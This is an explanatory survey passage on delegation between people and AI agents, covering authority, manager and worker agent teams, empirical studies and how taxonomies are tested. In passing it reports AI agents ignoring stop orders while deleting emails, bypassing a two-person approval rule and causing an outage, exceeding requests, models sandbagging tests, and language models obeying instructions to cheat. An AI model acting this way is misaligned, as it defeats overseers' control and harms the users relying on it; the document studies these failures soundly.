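Suppose a lawyer and an agent must both approve a reading of a contract before it goes to the client. If they approve a wrong reading, the client can complain only to the lawyer, who may reply that the agent had checked the clause. If the agent withholds approval and the client loses the deal, the lawyer has to answer for a decision he or she opposed. Hughes and Habli connect such cases with two problems from philosophy. A responsibility gap arises when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm, and the problem of many hands arises when so many contributed that no one's share is clear.

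The assistance game suggests a way to divide authority unequally between people and agents. Whether clause 31 of a contract lifts the cap on liability is a question about the text, so a lawyer who is usually wrong about such questions should defer to the agent. Whether the client should accept the risk depends on what the client wants, which the agent can only find out by asking, so even an agent that read contracts better than any lawyer would have no claim to make that decision.

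Giving a person the final decision does not guarantee that they exercise judgment. A lawyer who approves every recommendation without reading it is responsible in name but has checked nothing. People used the output unchanged in 21% of the lowest-stakes chatbot conversations and 13% of the highest-stakes ones, so they took more care when more depended on the result. However, they reworked the output less often in the highest-stakes conversations (52%) than in the tier below (60%), and more often just asked the chatbot to explain it. Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken human oversight where it matters most. An explanation can help a person find a mistake, but here it comes from the system that may have made the mistake.

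## Delegation to subordinate agents

Delegation means giving a task to another party, who acts on one's behalf with some freedom over how to do it. A person can delegate almost all the work to an agent and still keep final authority. In the four-mode scheme, delegation from a person to an agent is a hierarchical partnership. The scheme has no mode for a manager agent that delegates to worker agents, even though developers now often build such teams.

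### From handing over a task to taking it back

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind distinguish delegation from merely splitting a task into parts. Someone who delegates also passes on authority and responsibility, so must decide whom to trust and how far. The researchers propose a framework for delegation between people and agents in any combination, and argue that current systems rely too much on fixed rules of thumb.

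The delegator first chooses what to hand over. Of the eleven task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list, verifiability and reversibility probably matter most for this choice. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but open-ended research requires either extensive oversight or a lot of trust. A lawyer can throw away an agent's bad draft of a letter but can't take back a letter the agent has already sent.

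The time needed to check an agent's work can decide whether delegation is worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer needs 120 minutes to review a contract. Writing the order for an agent takes 10 minutes and checking its review takes 30, and in one case out of five the lawyer rejects the result and reviews the contract personally. Delegating then takes 10 + 30 + 0.2 × 120 = 64 minutes on average, a saving of almost half. But if checking the review takes as long as doing it, delegating takes 130 minutes even when the agent makes no mistakes. Without the check, nobody would notice the bad reviews. For short, routine tasks, Tomašev and colleagues expect the overhead to exceed the value of delegating, so the delegator should do the work.

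The delegator then writes a specification, which should state the subordinate's role, the resources it may use and how often it must report. It should also state how much freedom the subordinate has, which can range from carrying out a narrow instruction to dividing up the task and delegating the parts. Tomašev and colleagues want delegators to hand over only work whose outcome someone can verify precisely. If a task is too vague or complex for that, the delegator should keep dividing it until each part is small enough to check.

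Under this rule, a manager can miss problems in how the parts fit together. If one worker agent summarised clause 7 of the supply contract and another summarised clause 31, both summaries could pass every check, but the company would still miss its unlimited liability for data leaks unless the manager compared them.

The subordinate then needs permissions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) treats delegation as a temporary grant of permissions and separates it from ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it. The owner issues a digital credential to one particular agent. The credential expires at a set time, and the owner can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. A lawyer could use such a credential to let an agent read the company's contracts until Friday, but not write to any supplier. Once the credential expires, the lawyer is still responsible for what the agent did.

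During the work, the subordinate may report continuously, at intervals or only when something happens. The parties should agree beforehand on how it will report, since full activity logs can expose confidential data. The delegator checks the results against the specification at the end or at agreed points along the way.

A delegator may have to take a task back because the subordinate fails a check, exceeds its budget or stops responding, or because the delegator changes or cancels the task. Switching to another agent halfway may take longer than letting a slow one finish. A lawyer who takes over a half-finished review, for example, has to work out which clauses the agent has covered and whether its notes are reliable. If the agent has already done something irreversible, such as giving notice to a supplier, taking the task back only prevents further damage.

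### Demands on each side

A delegator has to split the task sensibly, judge who can do each part and recognise bad work, which takes different skills from doing the work itself. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the failures of agent teams in four domains and attributed most of them to the manager and only 32.4% to the workers. It also found that models that reason at length often do well on isolated tasks but fail as managers. The paper's explanation is that the growing record of the team's work fills up the manager's context, the text that a model can take into account at once. The manager's larger share of the failures makes the choice of manager especially important, but it doesn't prove that the manager is less reliable at each step, because a manager takes part in every task and each worker only in some.

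Delegators also have a limited span of control, the number of subordinates that one manager can supervise properly. For a person supervising agents, the limit depends on how many results they can check before they tire and miss errors. A company can add worker agents in seconds, but this doesn't give the supervisor more time to check their work.

The subordinate has to work out what the delegator wants, stay within its limits and report doubts. Reporting doubts is particularly hard when the difference in rank or experience is large. Aviation researchers call this difference the authority gradient, and a steep gradient leads to accidents when junior crew members don't speak up. Senior people can also give incomplete instructions because they overestimate what a junior knows. Tomašev and colleagues expect both problems among AI agents, partly because models tend to follow instructions and please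 whoever gives them.

Organisational researchers use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. Tomašev and colleagues argue that for current AI models, this zone includes nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. A slightly misunderstood order can then pass through a long chain of agents without any of them questioning it. For example, if each hand-over preserves the purpose of an order 95% of the time, five hand-overs preserve it only about 77% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to stop and ask when an order is permissible but ambiguous. But an agent that asks about everything saves the delegator little work.

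An agent can stay within its limits and still pursue the wrong goal. Economists study a similar difficulty, the principal-agent problem, in which the person doing the work has their own interests and may hide information from the person who delegated it. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents have no hidden agenda, although models have deliberately underperformed on tests in controlled experiments. An agent without one can still go wrong if its training rewarded something other than what the delegator wants, such as reviews that look thorough, whether or not they are.

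### Who delegates to whom

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies delegation by the number of people and AI systems involved, giving the number of people first.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| **Single/single** | A lawyer gives a contract to one agent |
| **Single/multi** | A lawyer has one agent review the contract and another check the review |
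| **Multi/single** | The legal and sales departments share an agent but want different things from it |
| **Multi/multi** | A company and its supplier each send an agent to negotiate |

An institution counts as a single person here if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. The two departments in the third row would therefore count as one person if they agreed on what they wanted.

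In all four types, people need three abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down. A person can have one ability without another, as when a lawyer can give an agent excellent instructions but has no way to stop it.

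Critch and Krueger think that research on how AI might cause human extinction concentrates too much on the single/single case. Their "multiplicity thesis" is that this case won't last, because once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, others will want to share control of it or build their own. As a warning, they cite the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, to which the trading algorithms of competing firms contributed. They also present the opposing view that institutions could coordinate the use of such systems without new technical methods, as countries did when they banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They don't try to settle which view is right, but argue for preparing before the problem arises.

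Their classification counts the parties without recording who gives orders to whom. A lawyer with four independent agents and a lawyer whose manager agent directs three worker agents are both single/multi cases. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) classify by the direction of delegation instead. In human delegation, a person assigns work to an agent. In agent delegation, the agent passes work to a person because it can't do it or isn't confident enough. In mutual delegation, which they call co-delegation, each can pass work to the other. An agent can also defer before taking on a task, by asking for more information or declining.

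Mutual delegation appears mostly in studies of creative work, such as drawing together, and is usually not the subject of the study. The evidence on agent delegation is more direct. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI passed tasks to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so.

An agent can pass work to a person without having authority over them. An agent that returns an unclear clause to a lawyer acts like a subordinate asking for help. A ride-hailing company's software, by contrast, does part of a manager's job, because it assigns trips to drivers and sets the standards the company judges them by. Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links such systems to stress, health risks and worse working conditions.

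### Advisers, coaches and delegates

How much people gain from delegating depends partly on whether they are willing to do it. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different private values for the colours, so a trade could benefit both sides. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could decline the help on any turn.

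The table shows which kind of help players wanted for future games and how each kind affected a group's total gains as a share of the largest possible gains. Groups without AI achieved a share of 0.537.

| Kind of help | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser** | 44.0% | +0.006 |
| **Coach** | 15.2% | +0.026 |
| **Delegate** | 19.3% | +0.084 |

The other 21.4% wanted no AI. Players therefore preferred the adviser, although groups gained most with the delegate. However, the delegate's benefit is uncertain. Its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for three comparisons, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

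Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29.4% of the adviser's offers before submitting them, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of players changed their own offer after hearing from the coach. The delegate's offers reached the other players unchanged.

The trades fit this explanation poorly. Players accepted almost the same number of AI-assisted offers in adviser games (158) as in delegate games (160), and these offers were worth nearly the same on average (3.20 and 3.29). Offers that players made without help differed more, and were worth 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. The delegate's bolder offers may have encouraged other players to make better ones. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have been more likely to play by hand when the alternative was to give up control.

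The rules of the game also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took more than ten seconds to answer, which left less time to read its advice and act on it. Nobody had told the players how well the AI played, so it was reasonable for them to want to check its suggestions. They risked only a small bonus by trusting a bad delegate. A lawyer has a better reason to prefer an adviser, because letting an agent negotiate without a veto risks a client's money and the lawyer has to explain the result.

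### Orders that leave the dishonest part unsaid

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a common test of honesty. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. Some reported the results themselves, while others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

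| Who reported, and how the person instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant, without a machine | About 95% |
| A machine, following an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on an example dataset that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine, given a goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A first study with 597 people and a second with 801, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues explain that people find cheating morally uncomfortable because they don't like to see themselves as dishonest. Someone can get a machine to cheat by turning a dial towards profit, without having to spell out the lie as they would in an instruction like "report 6 whenever I roll a 1".

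The size of the drop partly reflects how the researchers defined honesty. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so picking at random would count as honest about 14% of the time, which is almost the same as the observed rate. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the definition doesn't explain the whole effect.

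In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. They didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people to. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, although the researchers paid them for following instructions, while the language models nearly always obeyed. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all several generations old, so the rates may be quite different now. Explicitly banning the specific form of cheating in the user's message reduced cheating the most, but usually didn't stop it completely. This approach is also impractical, because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and ban it.

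These results reveal a conflict between two demands on a subordinate. A good subordinate works out what the delegator wants without being told every detail. But if the delegator wants something dishonest and prefers not to say so, an agent that infers intentions well will be better at providing it. The agent therefore needs limits that the delegator can't remove by being vague.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Generosity in that game protects both the group and the delegator. Köbis and colleagues' participants gained only by lying, so this finding is compatible with theirs.

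### A manager that can reject work

A developer can set exactly how much authority an agent has over the agents it delegates to. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) uses this control to test whether a manager's power to reject work improves the result. Theories of human organisations suggest it should, because a leader can force a team to settle on a clear position. Research on language models suggests the opposite, because models tend to give in to criticism from an authority even when their first answer was better.

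In the study, teams of agents wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. Each team had five roles. A researcher collected the data, an analyst looked for patterns, a writer produced the report, a critic checked it and a manager directed the process. A managed team and a flat team each wrote one report on every laptop, making 86 runs. For each laptop, the same models filled the same roles in both teams. The models were drawn at random from a pool of five that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

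In the managed team, the manager could reject any worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per run. In the flat team, it could only pass the work along and add comments that no agent had to follow. A panel of the same five models scored the reports from 1 to 5.

| | Flat team | Managed team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usefulness** | 4.72 | 4.62 | d = 0.42 in favour of flat |
| **Clarity of writing** | Higher | Lower | d = 0.34 in favour of flat |
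| **Tokens per report** | 49,370 | 74,781 | 51.5% more for managed |
| **Time per report** | 210 seconds | 282 seconds | 34.3% more for managed |

Here d is the average difference between the paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The flat team's advantage was fairly consistent but small, about a tenth of a point on both quality scores. It came mainly from deeper strategic analysis and more concise writing.

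The drafts show that the managed teams fell behind the flat teams during revision. Their first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports in length, vocabulary and the use of hedging words such as "may" and "could". After a revision, drafts had nearly two more hedging words per thousand words and typically kept 88% of the previous text. The writers rarely reconsidered the analysis and mostly just softened its claims and added qualifications. The managed teams' final reports were about as long as the flat teams' but contained 53% more hedging words.

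Clarity scores were also 0.14 points lower for each additional round of revision. This is weaker evidence, because managers probably sent back drafts that were already poor. Excluding three runs in which the system blocked the manager's request for a third revision also cuts the estimate by about half. In the 11 runs where the manager never used its authority, the managed reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though not significantly, so unused authority did no measurable harm.

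The teams differed in more than this authority, although Agachan and colleagues write that it was the only difference. The manager with authority read the team's entire record after every step, while the other read only the latest output. The two managers also had different instructions, and the managed team could take up to 15 steps instead of 9. The flat team never revised anything. The experiment therefore compares revision on command with no revision, and doesn't show whether a writer would have hedged just as much after a suggestion from a colleague.

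The scores have limits too, since language models judged the work of language models. The five judges' absolute scores agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.08 and 0.30), but each judge rated the flat reports as more useful. The result for clarity is more fragile, because it loses statistical significance if any one of three particular judges is left out. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written them. They chose the flat report in 21 of 39 decisions and disagreed with each other about which kind was better. Hedging may sometimes even improve a report by marking a claim that the data don't fully support.

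The paper's abstract goes further and states that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work. The experiment didn't show this. The verifiable part of the reports was the technical specifications, and all of them were correct in 85 of the 86 reports, so a manager had almost nothing to correct. Agachan and colleagues base the claim on other research, including a comparison in which teams with several layers did better on reading comprehension. They note that earlier comparisons changed whole systems at once, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to the manager's authority. Their advice to order a revision only after a failed check is sensible but hasn't been tested.

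### Which tasks suit a team with a manager

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, varied the task as well as the organisation. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, comparing a single agent with several kinds of team. The agents had the same tools and a matched limit on total steps. The table shows the single agent's success rate on five of the six tasks, and the relative change when a team did the task instead.

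| Task | Single agent | Manager and workers | Peers who discuss | Agents working separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| **Finding information on websites** | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| **Office tasks** | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| **Fixing software bugs** | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| **Crafting items in Minecraft** | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

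On the sixth task, work at a computer's command line, a manager lowered the success rate by 19.2%. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change from adding agents was −0.3%, though the change was very large on particular tasks.

Agents can work on the parts of a financial analysis at the same time, but crafting has to be done in sequence. To analyse a merger, one agent can read the news and regulatory decisions, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. The manager then combines their findings. A single agent has to do all this in sequence and tends to cover each part less thoroughly. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into position and then crafts the wall. A managed team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the lookup was instant and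 every agent could already see the inventory. The team had no more steps in total than the single agent, so its messages used up capacity it needed for the task.

The largest gain, +80.8%, came from a managed team, and the largest loss, −70.0%, came from agents who worked separately without a manager, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of having a manager. On financial analysis, peers had a success rate of 60.9% and a managed team 63.1%, so most of the improvement came from dividing the work rather than from having a manager. Peers did better than managed teams on three of the other four tasks in the table.

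A manager might still be useful for catching errors. Kim and colleagues estimate from run records that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a manager. These factors reflect the extra work that coordination failures caused. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, they found that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Error amplification also didn't significantly predict success after they controlled for other features of the teams.

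Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves less to improve, while coordination takes as much effort as before. But the rule has clear exceptions. A team of peers outperformed a single agent that already succeeded at 62.9% of office tasks, and a team with a manager did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded at only 34.4%. Their statistical model, which includes several measures of coordination, explained 37% of the variation in performance in held-out data, compared with 36% for a simpler version based on the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents.

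The study used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a stronger model passes any such threshold on more tasks. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested a newer model, GLM 5.2, on machine-learning competitions that people had previously entered. The agent had 24 hours to write and train programs on a single machine. The researchers then let it delegate to subagents, or ran three copies of it as peers, with or without messages between them.

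| Arrangement | Average share of human entries beaten | Competitions with a medal-winning score |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | 66.5% | 55.7% |
| **One agent with subagents** | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| **Three agents without messages** | 67.8% | 52.4% |
| **Three agents with messages** | 58.9% | 33.3% |

No arrangement did significantly better than the single agent. The test covered only 14 competitions, so it could have missed a small benefit, but three agents exchanging messages won clearly fewer medals than the single agent.

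Part of the problem was that agents could not dependably identify their best programs. If someone had picked each arrangement's best program using the hidden test results, three agents without messages would have beaten 71.8% of human entries, compared with 69.3% for one agent. The three agents lost about half of this advantage because they had to choose a program using their own, less reliable measurements.

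The single agent could also run its code and use any failures to guide its next attempt. A subagent starts with only what the main agent tells it, so it may lack details of earlier failures. Brilliantov and colleagues found hints that weaker models benefit more from elaborate structure. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, a system that imposed its own search procedure had a higher average than the single agent, though the uncertainty ranges for medals overlapped.

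Together, the three studies suggest that three features make a task suitable for a manager and workers: its parts are separate enough for agents to work on them at the same time, it has more material than one agent can cover well, and its results are easy to check. Financial analysis had the first two. The laptop reports had neither, because each role needed the output of the previous one and a single agent could easily have read the few reviews per product. The machine-learning competitions allowed parallel attempts, but the agents shared one machine and had trouble telling which attempt was best.

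By these criteria, a forty-page contract is poorly suited to a team. One agent can read all of it, and splitting it separates clauses that need to be read together. If the same company wanted to know which of its 3,000 contracts contained a clause like number 31, a manager with many workers would make much more sense. The workers could read different contracts in parallel and quote any matching clause, and the manager or the lawyer could check each quotation in seconds.

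## How the taxonomies are tested

A company can act on advice about managers and workers only if its staff can tell which arrangement they are looking at and the arrangements behave differently. Researchers can check both conditions, and a few others, with five tests of a taxonomy.

| Test | How to run it | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound construction** | Look for cases that fit no category, or more than one | Each case has exactly one place |
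| **Inter-coder agreement** | Have several people classify the same cases independently | Different readers can apply the rules in the same way |
| **Recovery from data** | Have people rate many features of each case, then look for dimensions statistically | The dimensions appear even when nobody has told the raters about them |
| **Prediction** | Check whether a case's category predicts an outcome, such as accuracy | The distinctions make a difference to results |
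| **Usefulness** | Give the scheme to some designers or investigators and not to others | People do better work with it |

*A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) requires the categories along each dimension to cover all the cases without overlapping. A scheme fails if there is a single counterexample, such as a manager agent and its workers that fit no cell in a grid. Adding a category called "other" always closes such a gap, but if a third of the cases end up there, the scheme still doesn't describe them.

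Cheng and colleagues' study of human relationships is a good example of how to test recovery, because equality emerged from ratings of 30 features. Agachan and colleagues tested prediction by varying a manager's power to reject work, and Kim and colleagues tested it by comparing 260 configurations. Tests of prediction should compare a category with simpler explanations, since it may only stand in for one of them. In Kim and colleagues' data, for example, detailed measures of coordination explained almost nothing that a simpler model did not.

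### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who assign labels at random will still agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders sort 100 interactions into the four modes and agree on 80. Each coder puts 40 interactions under hierarchical partnership and 20 under each of the other modes. If they had labelled at random in these proportions, both would have chosen hierarchical partnership with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and each of the other modes with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is 0.16 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.28, so

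kappa = (0.80 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.52 / 0.72 ≈ 0.72.

With only 100 interactions, this figure has a 95% margin of error of about 0.11 either way.

The same 80% agreement is much weaker evidence of reliable coding when one mode dominates. If both coders put 85 interactions under hierarchical partnership and 5 under each of the other modes, chance agreement rises to 0.73 and kappa falls to about 0.26. Samples of everyday AI use may well be similarly skewed, since people led most of the chatbot conversations that Shao and colleagues studied.

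Coders can reach a high kappa even when the categories are the wrong ones. Two coders who sorted interactions by the first letter of the agent's name could reach a kappa of 1. A more realistic danger is a codebook with a rule that decides a disputed question in advance. If coders must file every debate under "unequal", they will agree about every debate, however equal the debaters are. A low kappa doesn't prove that a distinction is unreal, because the instructions may be vague or the transcripts may leave out what coders need to know.

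### Where coders disagree

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on how to check that AI agents behave acceptably. It sorts them by main concern into five groups: behaviour, safety, change over time, regulation, and systems of several agents. A second reviewer classified all 262 papers without seeing the first reviewer's labels. The two agreed on 226 papers (86.3%), for a kappa of 0.812.

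Of the 36 disagreements, 12 were between behaviour and safety and six between regulation and safety. Behaviour and safety can overlap. An agent that deletes the wrong file, for example, has both behaved badly and done something unsafe, so careful readers can disagree about which label to choose when a scheme allows only one.

The overall kappa also obscures weaker agreement on "change over time". The published counts imply that both reviewers chose this category for only nine of the 15 papers that at least one of them put there, compared with 95 of 114 for behaviour. The paper's conclusion that few researchers study change over time still holds, since the first reviewer found 14 such papers and the second only 10, but the two reviewers' lists of those papers differ noticeably.

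The first reviewer also reclassified 85 papers after a week and matched the original label on 73 (85.9%). That sample included every paper the reviewer had been least sure about, so consistency on ordinary papers was probably higher. Still, some disagreement between two people comes from papers that one person might label differently the second time.

Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether people can apply the five categories, not whether the categories are complete or independent. Their collection of papers would be a poor test of completeness, because the search that supplied about half the records used the taxonomy's own vocabulary and so was less likely to find papers on a concern that the taxonomy omits.

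Agreement was much lower in *Three Pathways of Student-AI Interaction* (Zahra, 2026), which sorts students' dealings with an AI teaching assistant into three categories. In passive review, the student accepts what the AI writes; in direct question, the student fills a particular gap in knowledge; and in strategic dialogue, the student tests an idea against the AI's reasoning. Two coders classified 50 messages and agreed on 68%, for a kappa of 0.48. The categories really form a scale, and coders often have trouble with the middle of a scale. Direct question, the middle category, was involved in 11 of the 16 disagreements.

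Zahra also reports 80% agreement on strategic dialogue, but this figure overstates how well the coders agreed on which messages were strategic. One coder gave this label to 18 messages and the other to 12, but both chose it for only ten of the 20 messages that at least one of them labeled strategic. Most of the agreement comes from the 30 messages that neither coder considered strategic. Kappa for this yes-or-no question is about 0.53.

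The codebook classifies expressions of thanks and descriptions of the assignment as passive review, but a student who says thank you may have checked the answer thoroughly first. Better agreement between coders would not solve this problem, since they can easily agree that a message says thank you and still misjudge how the student reviewed the answer.

### Twelve ways an interaction fails

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, built their taxonomy from reports of real failures. They searched two public repositories of AI incidents and kept 695 cases in which an interaction between a person and a deployed agent broke down and harmed someone. Two researchers described what went wrong in 200 of these cases, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds until the definitions stopped changing. The resulting taxonomy has 12 modes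 of failure, divided into three stages.

They also coded how independently the agent was working. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes, while at high autonomy the agent decides and acts between the times the user is involved. The last column gives the two coders' kappa for each mode on a shared sample of 139 incidents.

| Failure | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy | Kappa |
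|---|---|---|---|
| ***During the interaction*** | | | |
| Unclear role of the agent | 88 | 25 | 0.93 |
| Unclear source of information | 224 | 40 | 0.92 |
| User can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 0.85 |
| User can't pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 | 0.85 |
| Agent exceeds the request | 261 | 91 | 0.89 |
| ***When something is wrong*** | | | |
| Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 | 0.80 |
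| No time to intervene | 60 | 54 | 0.91 |
| Attempt to stop or take over fails | 42 | 17 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | 0.79 |
| ***Over time*** | | | |
| Behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Unhealthy dependence on the agent | 54 | 5 | 0.81 |

The modes overlap by design, and the average incident has 1.6 of them. In effect, the coders answered 12 separate yes-or-no questions about each case. This avoids the forced choices that divided Mirto and colleagues' reviewers, but it fails a strict test of non-overlapping categories. The two coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.95 for the level of autonomy, but they had developed the definitions together, so nobody knows how well outsiders would apply them. Some figures also depend on few cases. If the shared sample was typical, it contained only about eight failed attempts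 to stop an agent.

Wang and colleagues screened 280 of the 2,775 incidents their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed around 230 in total. All 23 fitted an existing mode. Few taxonomies get a proper test of coverage like this, but 23 cases can't rule out a missing mode that accounts for up to about 12% of the relevant incidents the search missed.

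All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. For example, a chatbot exceeded a request when a student asked for a more professional headshot and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. An agent, OpenAI's Operator, did so by spending about $31 on a dozen eggs after a journalist asked it to find cheap ones nearby. Low-autonomy cases made up 65% of the collection, so they had more influence on which modes the researchers defined. Wang and colleagues point out that this weakens the finding that high autonomy needs no modes of its own.

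Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on how the agent is deployed, not only on the model. The egg purchase supports this, because a version of Operator that could only report back would have returned a list. But the incidents involve different models, tasks and years, and the high-autonomy cases are mostly recent. A proper test would give one model the same task under several arrangements, the kind of evaluation Wang and colleagues recommend. The counts also cover only what journalists and others reported, so they don't measure how often each failure happens.

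The incidents expose a weakness in any category defined by who is in charge. When an agent began deleting emails from a Meta employee's inbox, she repeatedly ordered it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the program, and more than 200 emails were permanently lost. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's permissions while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took down a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours. Both cases count as hierarchical partnerships on the four-mode grid, with a person above an agent, but the person's authority didn't work in either case when it was needed.

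### Language models as coders

Shao and colleagues could classify a quarter of a million conversations only because they used a model. A model can also apply the same codebook a second time at almost no expense, but it is difficult to know how far its labels can be trusted.

Zahra used GPT-5, since superseded, as a third coder. GPT-5 added a category that was not in the codebook, for students who asked whether a calculation was correct, and used it for 28% of the messages. The human coders had divided these messages between general and specific requests for improvement, which belong to different paths. The new category made GPT-5's labels hard to compare with the human coders' labels, but it also drew attention to a common kind of message that the codebook handled badly.

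Zahra then took a majority vote of all three coders and treated the result as independent support for the author's labels. The vote put 48%, 16% and 36% of messages on the three paths, close to the author's 46%, 18% and 36%. But the author cast one of the three votes, and similar totals can result from different decisions about individual messages.

Raters may also agree on a thing's category but not on its degree. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) sorted 51 defects in the written instructions for a seven-agent system into seven categories. A check on 18 of the defects gave a kappa of 0.80 for category but 0.46 for severity. Calboreanu cautions that this was not a validation with human raters, and with 18 defects, changing a single label moves raw agreement by more than five percentage points. If the gap is real, coders are likely to disagree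 about the equality axis, which requires them to judge degree. They should disagree much less about whether the other party is human.

Models may also share blind spots. In Calboreanu's study, Claude inspected instructions written by and for models of its own family, so it could have missed the same problems as the writer. On a small test document with five planted defects, models from four companies together found all five. Using coders from several developers is therefore a sensible precaution. Running one model twice measures only its consistency, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

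People still have to check a random sample, including cases in which the model found nothing. The medical experts who reviewed failures flagged by an automated auditor measured its false alarms but could not find the failures it had missed.

Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain the information needed to classify an interaction, so a better model won't help. In *Socioduality*, Çögenli (2026) proposes a unit of interaction with two links. For example, the AI's reply must respond to what the person did, and the person's next move must respond to that reply. Two series of evaluations by models on three records left some disagreement, mostly about the second link, which is essential to a symbiotic partnership. If a lawyer repeats her reading of a clause after the agent objects, she may have weighed the objection or ignored it, and only she knows which. Çögenli sensibly lets coders mark such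 cases as indeterminate.

### An audit of the four-mode scheme

In *Nature's Insight*, Liu and colleagues say they favoured papers from leading conferences and journals, mixed older and newer work, and sought a balance among their four kinds of reasoning. Because they selected papers to represent the categories, the presence of papers in every category is not evidence that the categories fit the field. They do not report how many papers they considered or rejected, whereas Mirto and colleagues document how they narrowed 4,767 records to 262 papers.

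Neither that account nor the survey's treatment of interaction mentions independent coders, a statistical search for dimensions, or a trial with designers. Liu and colleagues present the four modes as a way to organise the literature, and they may not have thought this required a test. Without one, the examples are the only evidence that the modes can be applied, so it matters whether Liu and colleagues classify the examples consistently.

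The paper's text presents MAD and ChatEval as examples of adversarial interaction, but its table of representative systems describes MAD as "encouraging cooperative behaviors" and ChatEval as a "benchmark for cooperative agents". The table sorts its ten systems only by whether a human takes part. It has no column for equality, so the paper never assigns a mode to three systems that appear only in the table.

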